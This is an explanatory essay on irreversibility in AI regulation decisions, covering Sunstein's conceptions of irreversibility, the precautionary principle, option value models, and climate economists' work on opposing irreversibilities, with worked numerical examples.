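# Irreversibility on both sides of decisions to develop or regulate AI

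## What makes a decision about AI irreversible?

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or can undo them only at high cost or after a long time. People on both sides of the debate about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) cite irreversibility. Some fear that rules made too early will become permanent, and others fear that systems released without rules will never come back under control. Both fears can be right at once, as environmental lawyers and climate economists recognized before anyone applied the idea to AI.

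A legislature might consider requiring developers to hold a government licence before they release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. If it requires the licence, the law may stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone, because an agency acquires a budget, firms hire compliance staff, and established developers may come to favour a rule that keeps newcomers out. This is entrenchment, the process by which a technology or rule becomes hard to change because people, firms and institutions have adapted to it. The licence may also slow the country's developers while foreign ones carry on, using up any capability lead the country has, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present level of AI capability.

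If the legislature requires no licence, a developer may publish a dangerous model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the numbers that make up the trained model. Hospitals and banks may build their routines around systems that no official has examined. The government may also let its oversight capacity decline, losing the staff, expertise, legal powers and access it needs to examine AI systems and act on what it finds. A pause, which is a halt to some or all development of frontier models that is intended to be temporary, raises the same worries with more at stake.

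### What "irreversible" can mean

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough, because time runs one way. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it cannot change what happened on that land in May. This sense of the word is too broad to help anyone choose between AI policies, since it covers both a licence that holds a model back for six months and a release that the developer withdraws after a week. Environmentalists who worry about irreversibility mean a large and lasting change in conditions. Even that justifies special caution only if the change is for the worse and reaches a certain size. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but too minor to require special caution.

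A more useful reading treats irreversibility as an aspect of seriousness. An effect is then irreversible when restoring the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult on the timescale that matters. Pollution that kills 200 people does more harm than pollution that makes 200 people ill, partly because death is permanent. American courts use irreversibility in roughly this way when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until the court has decided the case. The plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, and the harm must also be serious. For Sunstein, the drawback is that irreversibility then adds little of its own, because a rule about irreversible harm becomes one part of a rule about significant or catastrophic harm.

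When restoration is the test, reversibility is a matter of degree. People can replant a lost forest, clear a developed site or repeal a licensing law, but these reversals differ in how much they cost and how long they take. Taking five years to repeal a rule may matter little in bridge-building but a great deal in a field where developers replace their best models within months. Legislators can also make reversal easier in advance. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms operate under relaxed or adapted rules in a supervised trial for a limited time, so that officials can see how an arrangement works before they extend it to everyone.

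Economists mean something more technical. For them an investment is irreversible when it is a sunk cost, a cost that the investor cannot recover by reversing the decision. Advertising is the plain case. Office computers are a partial one, because they sell second-hand for much less than they cost, while money in a bank account is hardly sunk at all. Someone who sinks a cost gives up more than the money, since the chance to wait and decide with better information goes too. That chance has a price, called option value: the extra value of a choice that leaves a later decision open while information is still arriving. (Economists have a formal theory of when it is worth paying for.)

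It also matters how people learn about a technology's harms. They may learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology (learning by waiting), or by using it or scaling it up (learning by doing). If a model's faults appear only in use, a licensing requirement that delays use also delays finding them.

The counterpart to a sunk cost is a sunk benefit, which comes from acting early to prevent lasting harm that later action could not undo. Judge Richard Posner, whose argument Sunstein discusses, favoured early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions because the gases accumulate in the atmosphere and are practically impossible to remove. Modest cuts now preserve the option of slowing the warming later at a lower cost. A licence that kept one truly dangerous set of model weights off the internet would produce the same kind of benefit.

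People also see the extinction of a species as the loss of something unique, which no sum of money can match. Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable, meaning that people do not value a tiger, a friendship or a beach on the same scale as cash, or as one another. He does not take this to mean that such goods are infinitely valuable, since people trade them against others every day. Parents, for example, take some precautions for their children and decline others. Releasing a model and delaying one can both lead to incommensurable losses: a person may be killed with a weapon that the released model helped to design, or a patient may die waiting for a treatment that the delayed model would have helped to find.

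Sunstein keeps two conceptions of irreversibility, the economic one (option value) and the ethical one (incommensurability). Only the economic one leads to a definite policy, a readiness to spend more on precautions. The ethical one affects how people should think about a loss when they put a figure on it, but it doesn't determine the figure.

### The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to withhold protection. Under Sunstein's version, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible loss and do not know its timing, size or likelihood should be willing to spend money or accept other burdens to keep their ability to prevent it. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) later described the principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo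 while new information comes in.

Requiring a licence before release means that users go without the model for some months and that someone must bear the expense of testing and paperwork. In return, the government can refuse a release after it has seen the test results. If the tests find nothing alarming, the model is released and the delay and expense are not recovered, just as a householder does not get an insurance premium back after a year without a fire. Whether requiring the licence was sensible depends on what officials knew at the time, and on the delay and expense involved.

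The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to set out any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. In a 1989 case, Stephen Breyer, then a circuit judge, explained why the timing of that analysis matters. The harm that the statute guards against begins when officials decide without the analysis, because people are reluctant to tear down a project that is nearly complete. On Breyer's account, the psychology of officials can make a decision hard to reverse before any environmental damage occurs. The same reasoning applies readily to a ministry halfway through installing an AI system.

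The principle is straightforward when one option is irreversible and the other is not, but Sunstein objects that often both are. Cuts in fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which threatens irreversible harms of its own. They also require capital that a utility cannot recover once it has replaced its plant. Regulators are often dealing, in his phrase, with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". In a forestry dispute, an injunction against a logging road would protect the woods from the road, but if the road is needed to remove diseased trees, the injunction lets the infection spread and so causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Sunstein had already acknowledged in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulation itself may cause irreversible harm.

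Uncertainty combined with irreversibility therefore does not settle whether to act early or late. The economist Anthony Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes, concluded that in climate policy the same conditions can, in the abstract, justify either slower or faster investment in emission control. The choice has to depend on how likely and how large the losses on each side are. This objection is not a defence of doing nothing, though readers sometimes take it for one. Sunstein himself set it out and still judged that the irreversible losses from climate change justified the irreversible costs of greater cuts in emissions.

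Two of Sunstein's qualifications bear on a licence. First, later generations will probably be richer and better informed, which favours leaving some problems to them, though waiting may also narrow their options. Second, flexibility is not always desirable. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he did not trust his later judgement, and a constitution binds a country in a similar way. Sunstein calls the benefit of such arrangements precommitment value. A legislature that expects heavy lobbying from AI companies might want a licensing law that is hard to repeal.

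### Does strong precaution forbid every course?

The objection about irreversibilities grew out of a broader attack on the precautionary principle. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) distinguishes weak versions of the principle from strong ones. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, is comparatively weak. It rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, as strong versions do. Licensing AI also does this, because the developer must make the case for release.

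Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle, taken seriously, "leads in no direction at all". Every course, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids every course. The principle would forbid even a licensing scheme for AI if the scheme held back a system that detects tumours. He argued that people think the principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses from the status quo more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and neglect the side effects of regulation.

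Critics answered that this was a caricature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the usual rejoinder that the charge of paralysis rests on unstated assumptions that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most formulations require a severe danger, and case studies of past regulatory failures suggest that the harms on the two sides are seldom balanced. This answers the general charge, but it helps less when acting and not acting both carry severe dangers, as people who oppose AI licensing on national security grounds believe they do.

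Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, gave the more practical answer that strong precaution is already ordinary American law. Drug companies must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before they sell a new medicine. Pesticide makers, operators of hazardous waste sites and owners of nuclear plants must also get permission first, and none of these industries has come to a halt. Applicants must show that the activity meets a standard chosen by the legislature, which may be a comparison of costs and benefits; they don't have to prove that there is no risk. Sachs also concedes that licensing can be burdensome and open to political favouritism, and that review by an underfunded and understaffed agency may be no more than a "fig leaf". He cites the lax federal oversight that preceded the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

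Sachs is right that licensing need not paralyse anyone, but that is because a legislature has already decided which party must justify itself, and how fully. Legislators weigh the harms on both sides, as Sunstein wanted, when they write the statute. They would need to make the same judgement before creating a licence for frontier AI, and they cannot derive it from the precautionary principle.

Another reply accepts that both sides carry losses but denies that the losses are alike. Resilience's *Why the precautionary principle doesn’t cut both ways* argues that damage to the biosphere is different in kind from the "transient loss of wealth" that environmental rules may cause. Sinden (2010) made a similar case during the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*. She argued that if the alternative to offshore drilling is saving energy,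 drilling risks irreversible catastrophe while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. She granted that the choice is harder if the alternative is nuclear power.

The asymmetry is sharpest for *ruin*, a term from probability and insurance for losses from which there is no recovery. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats precaution as decisive for ruin and as one consideration among several for everything else. The reason is that repeated risks of ruin accumulate. If each exposure to a hazard carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. At a risk of 1 per cent per exposure, the chance of surviving 100 exposures is about 37 per cent. A society that keeps accepting small risks of ruin should expect ruin eventually, whereas it can recover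 from an ordinary loss, even a large one.

Some economic losses last, however. The Bush Center's *Environment v Economy* estimates that every $100 billion of public support for clean energy costs over 0.40 per cent of national output, and that yearly reductions of about that size, compounded over a generation, would roughly equal the gap in income per head between the United States and Italy. Even if that estimate is right, a country as rich as Italy is not ruined and can still grow. But people who would have lived longer in a richer country do not get those years back. The reply to Sunstein therefore holds better for whole economies than for the individuals in them. It also cannot be applied unchanged to AI, because people fear that regulation would permanently shift power to a rival state as well as reduce income.

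### From the environment to AI

Sunstein developed these ideas for forests, endangered species and the climate, and Sunstein (2010), *Irreversibility*, extended them to public health questions such as the overuse of antibiotics. He has since written a book on AI, *Imperfect Oracle*. According to the episode description of the Scaling Laws podcast interview *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do* (2025), the book covers when people should trust algorithms over their own judgement and why AI cannot predict revolutions or coin flips. Sunstein (2024), *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, is more relevant to when AI should be regulated, because it discusses regulation where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. He describes its closing paragraphs as possibly a "(mildly desperate) request for help", which is a reason for caution about arguments that end by telling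 regulators to compare likelihoods.

Others have applied the argument to AI and reached different conclusions. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) draws on Sunstein's account of precaution to argue that precaution should not be the default because it treats innovation as guilty until proven innocent. Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) finds that weak precaution is compatible with the weak form of its supposed rival, the principle that regulators should protect innovation, because both require a full account of the losses from mistaken decisions. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to act later.

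These recommendations depend on how permanent each loss would be, and people on each side tend to assume that the loss they fear would be permanent. This section describes the five losses cited most often and the conditions under which each would be permanent.

| Supposed irreversibility | Choice blamed for it | What would have to be true for it to be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting rules | Regulating | Legislators never repeal or loosen the rules, even when the evidence turns against them, or the halted technology fails to recover after they do. |
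| Lost leads | Regulating | No later spending, imitation or change of policy lets the country catch up, or the rival uses its lead to prevent it. |
| Entrenched systems | Leaving AI alone | Switching always costs users more than it gains them, and neither a better product nor a new law changes that. |
| Released weights | Leaving AI alone | Usable copies survive every attempt at removal, and they stay dangerous because defences never catch up. |
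| Lost oversight capacity | Leaving AI alone | The government cannot rebuild its staff, powers and access, or can do so only after the harm they would have prevented. |

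## When is it worth paying to keep a choice open?

Sunstein explains options with the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that would cost more to mine than it would sell for. The owner can mine if mining later becomes cheaper, and otherwise loses only the price of the land. Regulators gain a similar option when they hold back a technology until they know more about it. Whether the option justifies what is lost by waiting depends on what they may learn and what they could still do in response.

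### The redwood forest

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Logging would destroy the forest permanently, and the authorities did not yet know how much people would value it later. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should reduce the expected benefits of logging to account for the options it would close. The economist Claude Henry published the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

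Mäler and Fisher's *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* sets out the reasoning in two periods. Suppose, for example, that an official is deciding whether to log a forest. In the second period, the logged land will be worth 6, while the standing forest will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability. If the official has to settle the forest's future today, logging is the better plan because 6 is more than the standing forest's average value of 5. If the official can wait one period and learn the forest's value, they will keep it if it is worth 10 and otherwise log it for 6, which makes 8 on average. The difference of 2 between these plans is the option value. Logging today is worthwhile only if it brings in at least 2 more during the first period than leaving the trees standing.

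If *S* is the later value of the standing forest, *L* is that of the logged land, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, the option value is E[max(*S*, *L*)] − max(E[*S*], E[*L*]). It is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning *S* and *L* cannot do worse on average than someone who chooses before.

*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) gives an example of what people may learn by leaving land alone. Botanists found a wild perennial grass, related to corn, in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development. Farmers sow corn every year, so a successful cross between the two might save American farmers about $4 billion a year, though Fisher and Krutilla call the figure highly conjectural. If developers had cleared the area first, nobody could have used the grass.

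Fisher later stated three general conditions, in a passage that Sunstein quotes: the costs and benefits of the alternatives are uncertain, time may reduce that uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible. Reversible alternatives then have extra value. The argument fails if any condition is missing. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, imagines a planner who knows exactly what a wilderness and a commercial resort would each be worth for the next 200 years. That planner could pick the better one and never regret it, even if the choice were permanent. A planner who expects to learn nothing may as well decide using today's expected values. And if every choice were freely reversible, the planner could undo a mistake as soon as it was noticed.

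Even a small option value can change a decision. Mäler and Fisher describe a 1996 study of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand by Fisher and two colleagues. The researchers divided the land into four plots and compared preserving them, allowing small-scale farming and gathering, and irreversibly converting them to permanent agriculture and eucalyptus plantations. Nobody knew what preservation would be worth in later periods. It would be worth more if the park kept a viable elephant population, and much less if tourism declined. Option value was only 1.6 per cent of the land's total value, but allowing for learning, rather than using averages alone, changed the best plan from developing one of the inner plots, which would have halved the local parkland, to keeping that plot as parkland.

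### What changes when both choices may be permanent

In the redwood forest only logging was permanent. A second example allows either choice to be permanent; its numbers are invented and describe no real technology. A government must allow or ban a technology that is harmful with probability *p* = 0.3 and otherwise benign. If the government allows it, the country loses *D* = 100 in each period if the technology is harmful and gains *B* = 40 in each period if it is benign. A ban yields 0. There are two periods, which count equally, and everyone learns the truth after the first, whether or not anyone has used the technology. (That is learning by waiting, and it may not be how people learn about AI.)

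Once the government learns the truth, it will want to correct any mistake, but it may be unable to. With probability *d* it cannot undo deployment, perhaps because copies of a model's weights cannot be recalled. With probability *r* it cannot lift the ban, perhaps because an agency and the firms that have adapted to the ban defend it. Mäler and Fisher also treat irreversibility as uncertain, and find that the best amount of early development falls as the probability of irreversibility rises.

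If the government allows the technology, the expected harm in the first period is *pD* = 0.3 × 100 = 30. The harm continues into the second period only if nobody can withdraw the technology, which adds 30*d*. If the government bans it, the expected benefit that people miss in the first period is (1 − *p*)*B* = 0.7 × 40 = 28. They miss it again in the second period only if the ban cannot be lifted, which adds 28*r*. The government should therefore ban the technology now if

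*pD*(1 + *d*) > (1 − *p*)*B*(1 + *r*), which here means 30(1 + *d*) > 28(1 + *r*).

| What is irreversible | Expected harm if allowed | Expected benefit missed if banned | Better choice | Expected value of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (*d* = 0, *r* = 0) | 30 | 28 | Ban | 28 |
| Deployment only (*d* = 1, *r* = 0) | 60 | 28 | Ban | 28 |
| The ban only (*d* = 0, *r* = 1) | 30 | 56 | Allow | 26 |
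| Both (*d* = 1, *r* = 1) | 60 | 56 | Ban | 0 |

When only deployment is irreversible, the case for a ban is strong. The ban is worth 28 because the government can lift it if the technology proves benign. All of that is option value, because a government that expected to learn nothing would get 0 from the ban. It would keep the ban in the second period, since allowing the technology on the present odds has an expected value of −2. When only the ban is irreversible, allowing the technology has the same option value of 28, because the government can withdraw the technology if it proves harmful. That far outweighs the expected loss of 2 in the first period.

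In the formula, *d* multiplies only the harm and *r* only the benefit. Pindyck, who also built both irreversibilities into a continuous-time model of climate policy, draws a matching distinction between a "bad news principle" and a "good news principle". If a pollutant stays in the air for decades, the decision to limit it depends on the chance that it proves more harmful than expected, because a government can always relax a limit that was too strict. If the equipment for reducing pollution is a sunk cost, the decision depends on the chance that the pollutant proves less harmful than expected, because the money spent on the equipment can't be recovered.

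When both choices are fully irreversible, the comparison is 60 against 56, which is double 30 against 28. The government can therefore compare expected values and ignore irreversibility. The same is true whenever *d* equals *r*, because the two brackets cancel. Irreversibility still leaves the country worse off, since its better choice is now worth 0. Regaining the ability to lift the ban would be worth 28 to the country, and regaining the ability to withdraw the technology would be worth 26, so it could sensibly spend a good deal on either.

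The irreversibility of one option is therefore not a reason to reject it until someone has checked whether the other is irreversible too. Officials who know only that a ban would be permanent cannot tell what to do, because they should allow the technology if they could later withdraw it and ban it if they could not. Knowing only that deployment would be permanent is not enough in general either. With these numbers, the ban is better whenever deployment is permanent, but if the probability of harm were 0.25, the expected harm would be 50 and the missed benefit 30(1 + *r*). The government should then ban the technology if it could later lift the ban and allow it if it could not.

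In between, the answer depends on the relative size of *d* and *r*. If there is an even chance that the ban will stick, the ban is the better choice only if the chance that deployment will stick is above 40 per cent. With one period left after the truth comes out, irreversibility can outweigh at most a twofold difference between expected harm and expected benefit. It matters more which mistake people could correct when they expect to live with a mistake for longer. If *n* periods are left, the brackets become (1 + *nd*) and (1 + *nr*), and over ten periods irreversibility could outweigh up to an elevenfold difference.

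### When does the prospect of learning justify early caution?

Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that when a choice is all or nothing and one option is irreversible, the prospect of better information may lead someone to delay the irreversible step, but will never lead someone who would otherwise have waited to take it. Publishing a model's weights is close to such a choice.

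Many decisions are about how much to do. Epstein imagined a planner who can pave any share of a stretch of farmland for highways but can never turn a highway back into a farm. If welfare is the sum of what people enjoy in each period, the planner paves less now when better information is on the way, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. But the result need not carry over to someone deciding how much wealth to spend and how much to save, even though spending is also irreversible. Someone who will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to save more now, so that they have money to invest then. They also have a reason to spend more now, because better-informed choices later make the future less of a worry.

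Which reason is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they grow richer. At a value of 1, a 1 per cent rise in wealth is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. In Epstein's model, the prospect of information makes people save more if their relative risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

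Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found the same dividing line for a product whose harm builds up with use, as with greenhouse gases or asbestos. They compared two economies that face the same risk, where scientists in one will learn more about it than scientists in the other. The prospect of learning more is a reason to put off sacrifices, a strategy they call "learn then act", because people can later match their efforts to the actual danger. But planning to adjust later also means taking on a larger future risk, as seen from today, which is a reason to limit use now.

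Their condition compares two properties of the utility function *v*, which measures how much people value what they consume. Absolute risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike risk, and prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more they save when their future income becomes riskier. The prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. When relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, it must again be below 1. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". The condition is essentially the same whether or not people can undo their early consumption, so irreversibility does not justify earlier prevention when the condition fails.

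Other work doesn't settle the question either. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that it fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. *Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) accepts that the effect supports flexibility, but judges that the general advice to preserve more flexibility under more uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" because other effects interfere, such as the wish to pass on more wealth when the future is more uncertain.

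The case for keeping a choice open also weakens when people can pay to reverse a step. Mäler and Fisher replaced the assumption that development is permanent with a fixed cost for each unit of land restored, and the general result no longer held. The prospect of more information could then justify either more early development or less. They suggest this may explain why serious scholars had drawn opposite conclusions about greenhouse gas emissions. Most of the losses people fear from AI, and from rules about it, are reversible at some cost, so expecting to know more soon is not by itself a reason to go slowly. It is a much better reason when the step is all or nothing and nobody can reverse it.

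Keeping a choice open has option value only if someone will act on what is learned. Epstein showed that losing some of the information makes no difference to today's decision if the lost detail would not have changed the later one. In the example with the invented technology, suppose that only deployment is irreversible, so that the ban is worth 28. If officials would keep the ban even after learning that the technology is benign, it is worth 0. If they would lift it even after learning that the technology is harmful, it is worth −2. The option value is zero in both cases, even if the law lets officials respond to the evidence. A pause in AI development therefore has option value only if those who order it would end it on some findings and extend it on others.

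## What did climate economists find when both sides were irreversible?

Climate policy is a real case in which both choices are hard to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and a power company that scraps its coal plants to build cleaner ones cannot get the money back. Since the early 1990s, economists have built models that include both facts to find out how soon governments should cut emissions. Their results differ, largely because the economists made different assumptions about what a later government will still be able to do.

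### From "wait and learn" to early cuts

In the 1990s some economists favoured what Sunstein calls "wait and learn", which meant paying for research first and making costly cuts only when the evidence of serious harm was clearer. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds influentially supported this view in 1996. *Technological Change and the Timing of Mitigation Measures* (Grübler and Messner, 1998) summarizes their objection that the emission paths then under discussion required near-term cuts that might be too difficult or too costly. If governments knew that carbon dioxide had to stay below 550 parts per million (ppm), about twice the pre-industrial level, they could put off most of the cuts, because distant costs count for less today and existing power plants could run until they wore out. In a 2000 book that Sunstein cites, Nordhaus and Boyer judged the loss from a ten-year delay to be "trivially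 small".

But governments did not know the ceiling. In *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997) kept 550 ppm as the average but assumed that the true ceiling might be 450, 550 or 650 ppm and would stay unknown for some decades. Substantial early cuts then became the better plan, because a country cannot rebuild its energy system quickly. A government that waits and then discovers that the ceiling is 450 ppm has to force the change at great expense. They advised paying early attention to the carbon content of new and replacement equipment, which would be bought anyway.

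In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner combined the option argument for modest early emissions cuts with the point that they might speed up the invention of cleaner technology. He thought the same reasoning applied to other catastrophic risks, such as those from genetically modified crops. Sunstein objected that the equipment for cutting emissions is a sunk cost too, but economists had by then been modelling the conflict between the two kinds of irreversibility for more than ten years.

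### Pindyck's threshold for acting

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) asks how harmful a pollutant has to become before a government should pay to stop it. The pollutant builds up in the air. Each year *E* tons are emitted and a share δ of the existing stock of *M* tons decays, so the stock changes at a rate of *E* − δ*M* tons per year. Pindyck set *E* at 300,000 tons and δ at 0.02.

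Each ton costs society θ dollars for every year it stays in the air. The cost is $20 today, but it may fall if farmers develop new techniques, or rise as populations change. Pindyck let θ move at random, with no trend and a volatility σ of 0.20, so it typically changes by about 20 per cent in a year. The government knows the current cost but not future costs. At any time it can permanently end emissions by paying an unrecoverable $2 billion, or $6,667 for each ton of yearly emissions.

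An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares that price with the harm avoided. At a discount rate *r* of 0.04, a ton emitted today does harm worth θ/(*r* + δ), or 20/0.06 = $333, because the harm shrinks by 4 per cent a year through discounting and by 2 per cent through decay. Preventing one ton every year for ever is worth $333/*r*, or $8,333. This is more than the price of $6,667, so the government should act, as it should whenever θ is above 6,667 × 0.04 × 0.06 = $16.

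This calculation leaves out the chance to wait. If θ falls while the government waits, it may never need to spend the $2 billion. If θ rises, it can still act, and it will have lost only what the extra emissions cost. Pindyck showed that including this chance multiplies the threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²). With his numbers γ is 2, so the threshold doubles and the government should wait until θ reaches $32. At $20, acting now would bring a net benefit of $0.5 billion, while the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion.

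The table applies his formula to other assumptions, changing one number at a time.

| What changes | Threshold ignoring the chance to wait | Threshold allowing for it | Decision when θ is $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $16 | $32 | Wait |
| Decay rate of 0.005 | $12 | $24 | Wait |
| No decay | $11 | $21 | Wait |
| Volatility of 0.40 | $16 | $60 | Wait |
| Discount rate of 0.02 | $5 | $14 | Act now |

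With no decay the damage is permanent, yet the threshold is still about $21, just above the present cost. (*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) notes that a decay rate of about 0.005 is closer to the consensus for greenhouse gases.) Permanence raises the cost of emissions, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counts. It does not change the doubling, because γ does not depend on δ. Each ton in this model does the same harm however many tons are already in the air, so past emissions leave a later government worse off without changing its best decision. That government can also stop emitting at any time. In the previous section, by contrast, permanence meant that nobody could withdraw the invented technology.

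Pindyck chose his numbers for illustration; 300,000 tons is tiny compared with the 36 billion tons of carbon dioxide that the world emitted in 2018. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* gives a complete proof of his formula for harm that rises in proportion to the stock, but corrects his solution for harm that rises with the square of the stock.

How often a government can act also matters. In the 2001 paper, Pindyck allowed it only two chances, now and in ten years, when θ would settle at either $10 or $30. Waiting in this version commits the country to ten more years of emissions, but a ten-year gap is closer to how often legislatures revise major environmental laws. Waiting was better by $87 million at a decay rate of 0.02, while acting now was better by $162 million at 0.01. When he widened the range to $0 or $40, waiting was better at both decay rates.

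In the 1998 paper, Pindyck also considered a government that could cut emissions in steps instead of all or nothing. Each further step cost more, and the harm per ton was expected to rise by 1 per cent a year. Without uncertainty, the best plan was to cut emissions at once from 300,000 tons to about 70,000, and then gradually to zero. Uncertainty made the first cut smaller, because the government still could not recover the cost of any step.

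### Why other models gave different answers

Kolstad had reached a less definite result in 1992, using a model in which the pollutant is permanent and governments learn more about it between decisions. Pindyck reports that faster learning in this model means lower emissions at first if the cost of the policy is not sunk, which agrees with Arrow and Fisher. If the cost is at least partly sunk, early emissions may be higher or lower. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the two incentives, which are to emit less than usual in case the damage proves lasting and to buy less pollution-control equipment in case it proves useless. In related work, Kolstad found temporary cuts better than permanent ones.

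Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet Epstein's conditions for determining whether learning favours caution. They then adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most of the parameter values they tried, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now. Their model did not include sunk equipment, so sunk equipment cannot explain this result.

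How these economists defined irreversible pollution partly explains the result. Kolstad and the Ulphs meant that a later government can cut its emissions to zero but cannot remove gas from the air. That limit matters only if the government would want emissions below zero. Pommeret and Prieur (2009) point out in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* that in Kolstad's simulations it never would. The permanence of the gas therefore had no effect on the result, while the sunk cost did.

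Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, modelled a catastrophe that reduces human welfare to zero for ever. If its yearly probability *p* is fixed, people discount the future at *r* + *p* instead of *r*, since they may not be there to enjoy it. If the probability rises with the stock of gas, cutting emissions also makes the catastrophe less likely. Narain and Fisher found that the build-up of gas then affected the best level of emissions more than sunk equipment did. But nobody in their model could act on new information, so they could not use it to measure what waiting to learn is worth. When they added learning in a numerical model, the result again favoured higher emissions.

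Pommeret and Prieur tried to let both irreversibilities affect the decision. Their government chooses how much to emit and can pay once for a clean-up that cuts pollution to whatever level it wants. If the clean-up costs about $27 per ton, a figure they took from Nordhaus's climate model, the government should pollute less than it would if it ignored both irreversibilities. The two effects cancel at about $10 per ton, and below that it should pollute more because it can clean up cheaply later. When uncertainty is greater, the government should emit less before the clean-up, but it should also wait until the harm is greater before cleaning up. Pommeret and Prieur expected their result to weaken if governments could clean up more than once. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* applies the same approach to a policy that speeds up the natural absorption of pollution.

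Saphores and Carr found that uncertainty about the environment has no simple effect when it is small, but that governments should curb emissions immediately when it is large enough. In Pindyck's table, more volatility in the cost of each ton always means a longer wait. More uncertainty can therefore favour opposite policies, depending on what people are uncertain about.

Any rule for waiting can fail when there is a tipping point, at which a small further change sets off large and lasting damage. In *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, Sims and Finnoff (2014) studied the Asian carp, an invasive fish spreading from the Mississippi towards the Great Lakes. They compared the point at which the fish become impossible to eradicate with the point at which the damage justifies the sunk cost of stopping them. Officials who wait for the second point can prevent permanent damage only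 if it comes before the first. Otherwise they will act too late, even though they have followed the rule correctly. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims observes that the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one in such models, and suggests that differing beliefs about how permanent the damage is may help explain why environmental disputes last so long.

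### What measurement has settled

Climate economists established in theory that no general rule favours waiting or acting when both have irreversible effects. Which is better depends on how long greenhouse gases and the equipment for cutting emissions last, how fast people learn, what clean energy costs and how much harm warming does. Economists had to look outside their models of options for estimates of these factors.

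The lifetimes are the best known. According to research that Narain and Fisher cite, 13 to 18 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emit will remain in the atmosphere for several thousand years, and the rest will decay over centuries. Power plants and cars last for years or decades. In *Reflections on Climate Policy*, Fisher and Le (2014) concluded that models that treat the two irreversibilities alike are misleading, and that only the climate irreversibility matters over so long a period. A country can correct an unnecessary investment in clean energy within a few decades at most, and cheaply if it waits until the equipment needs replacing.

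That conclusion also depends on how much weight people give to the distant future. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, $1 of harm today counts the same as $2,550 of harm in 200 years, compared with about $7 at a rate of 1 per cent. Fisher and Le argue for a very low rate on ethical grounds, which measurement cannot confirm or refute.

Fisher and Le make a stronger argument when they point out that fossil fuel equipment is also a sunk cost. A country that needs a new power station will sink money into it whether it chooses coal or solar, so acting early costs only the extra amount for the cleaner plant, if there is any. Pindyck's $2 billion fits a decision to scrap working plants better than a decision about what to build next. Some of the money would be well spent even if warming proved mild, because it would also reduce air pollution. Fisher and Le cite a 2010 estimate that put the health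 costs of air pollution from coal and oil at $120 billion in the United States alone.
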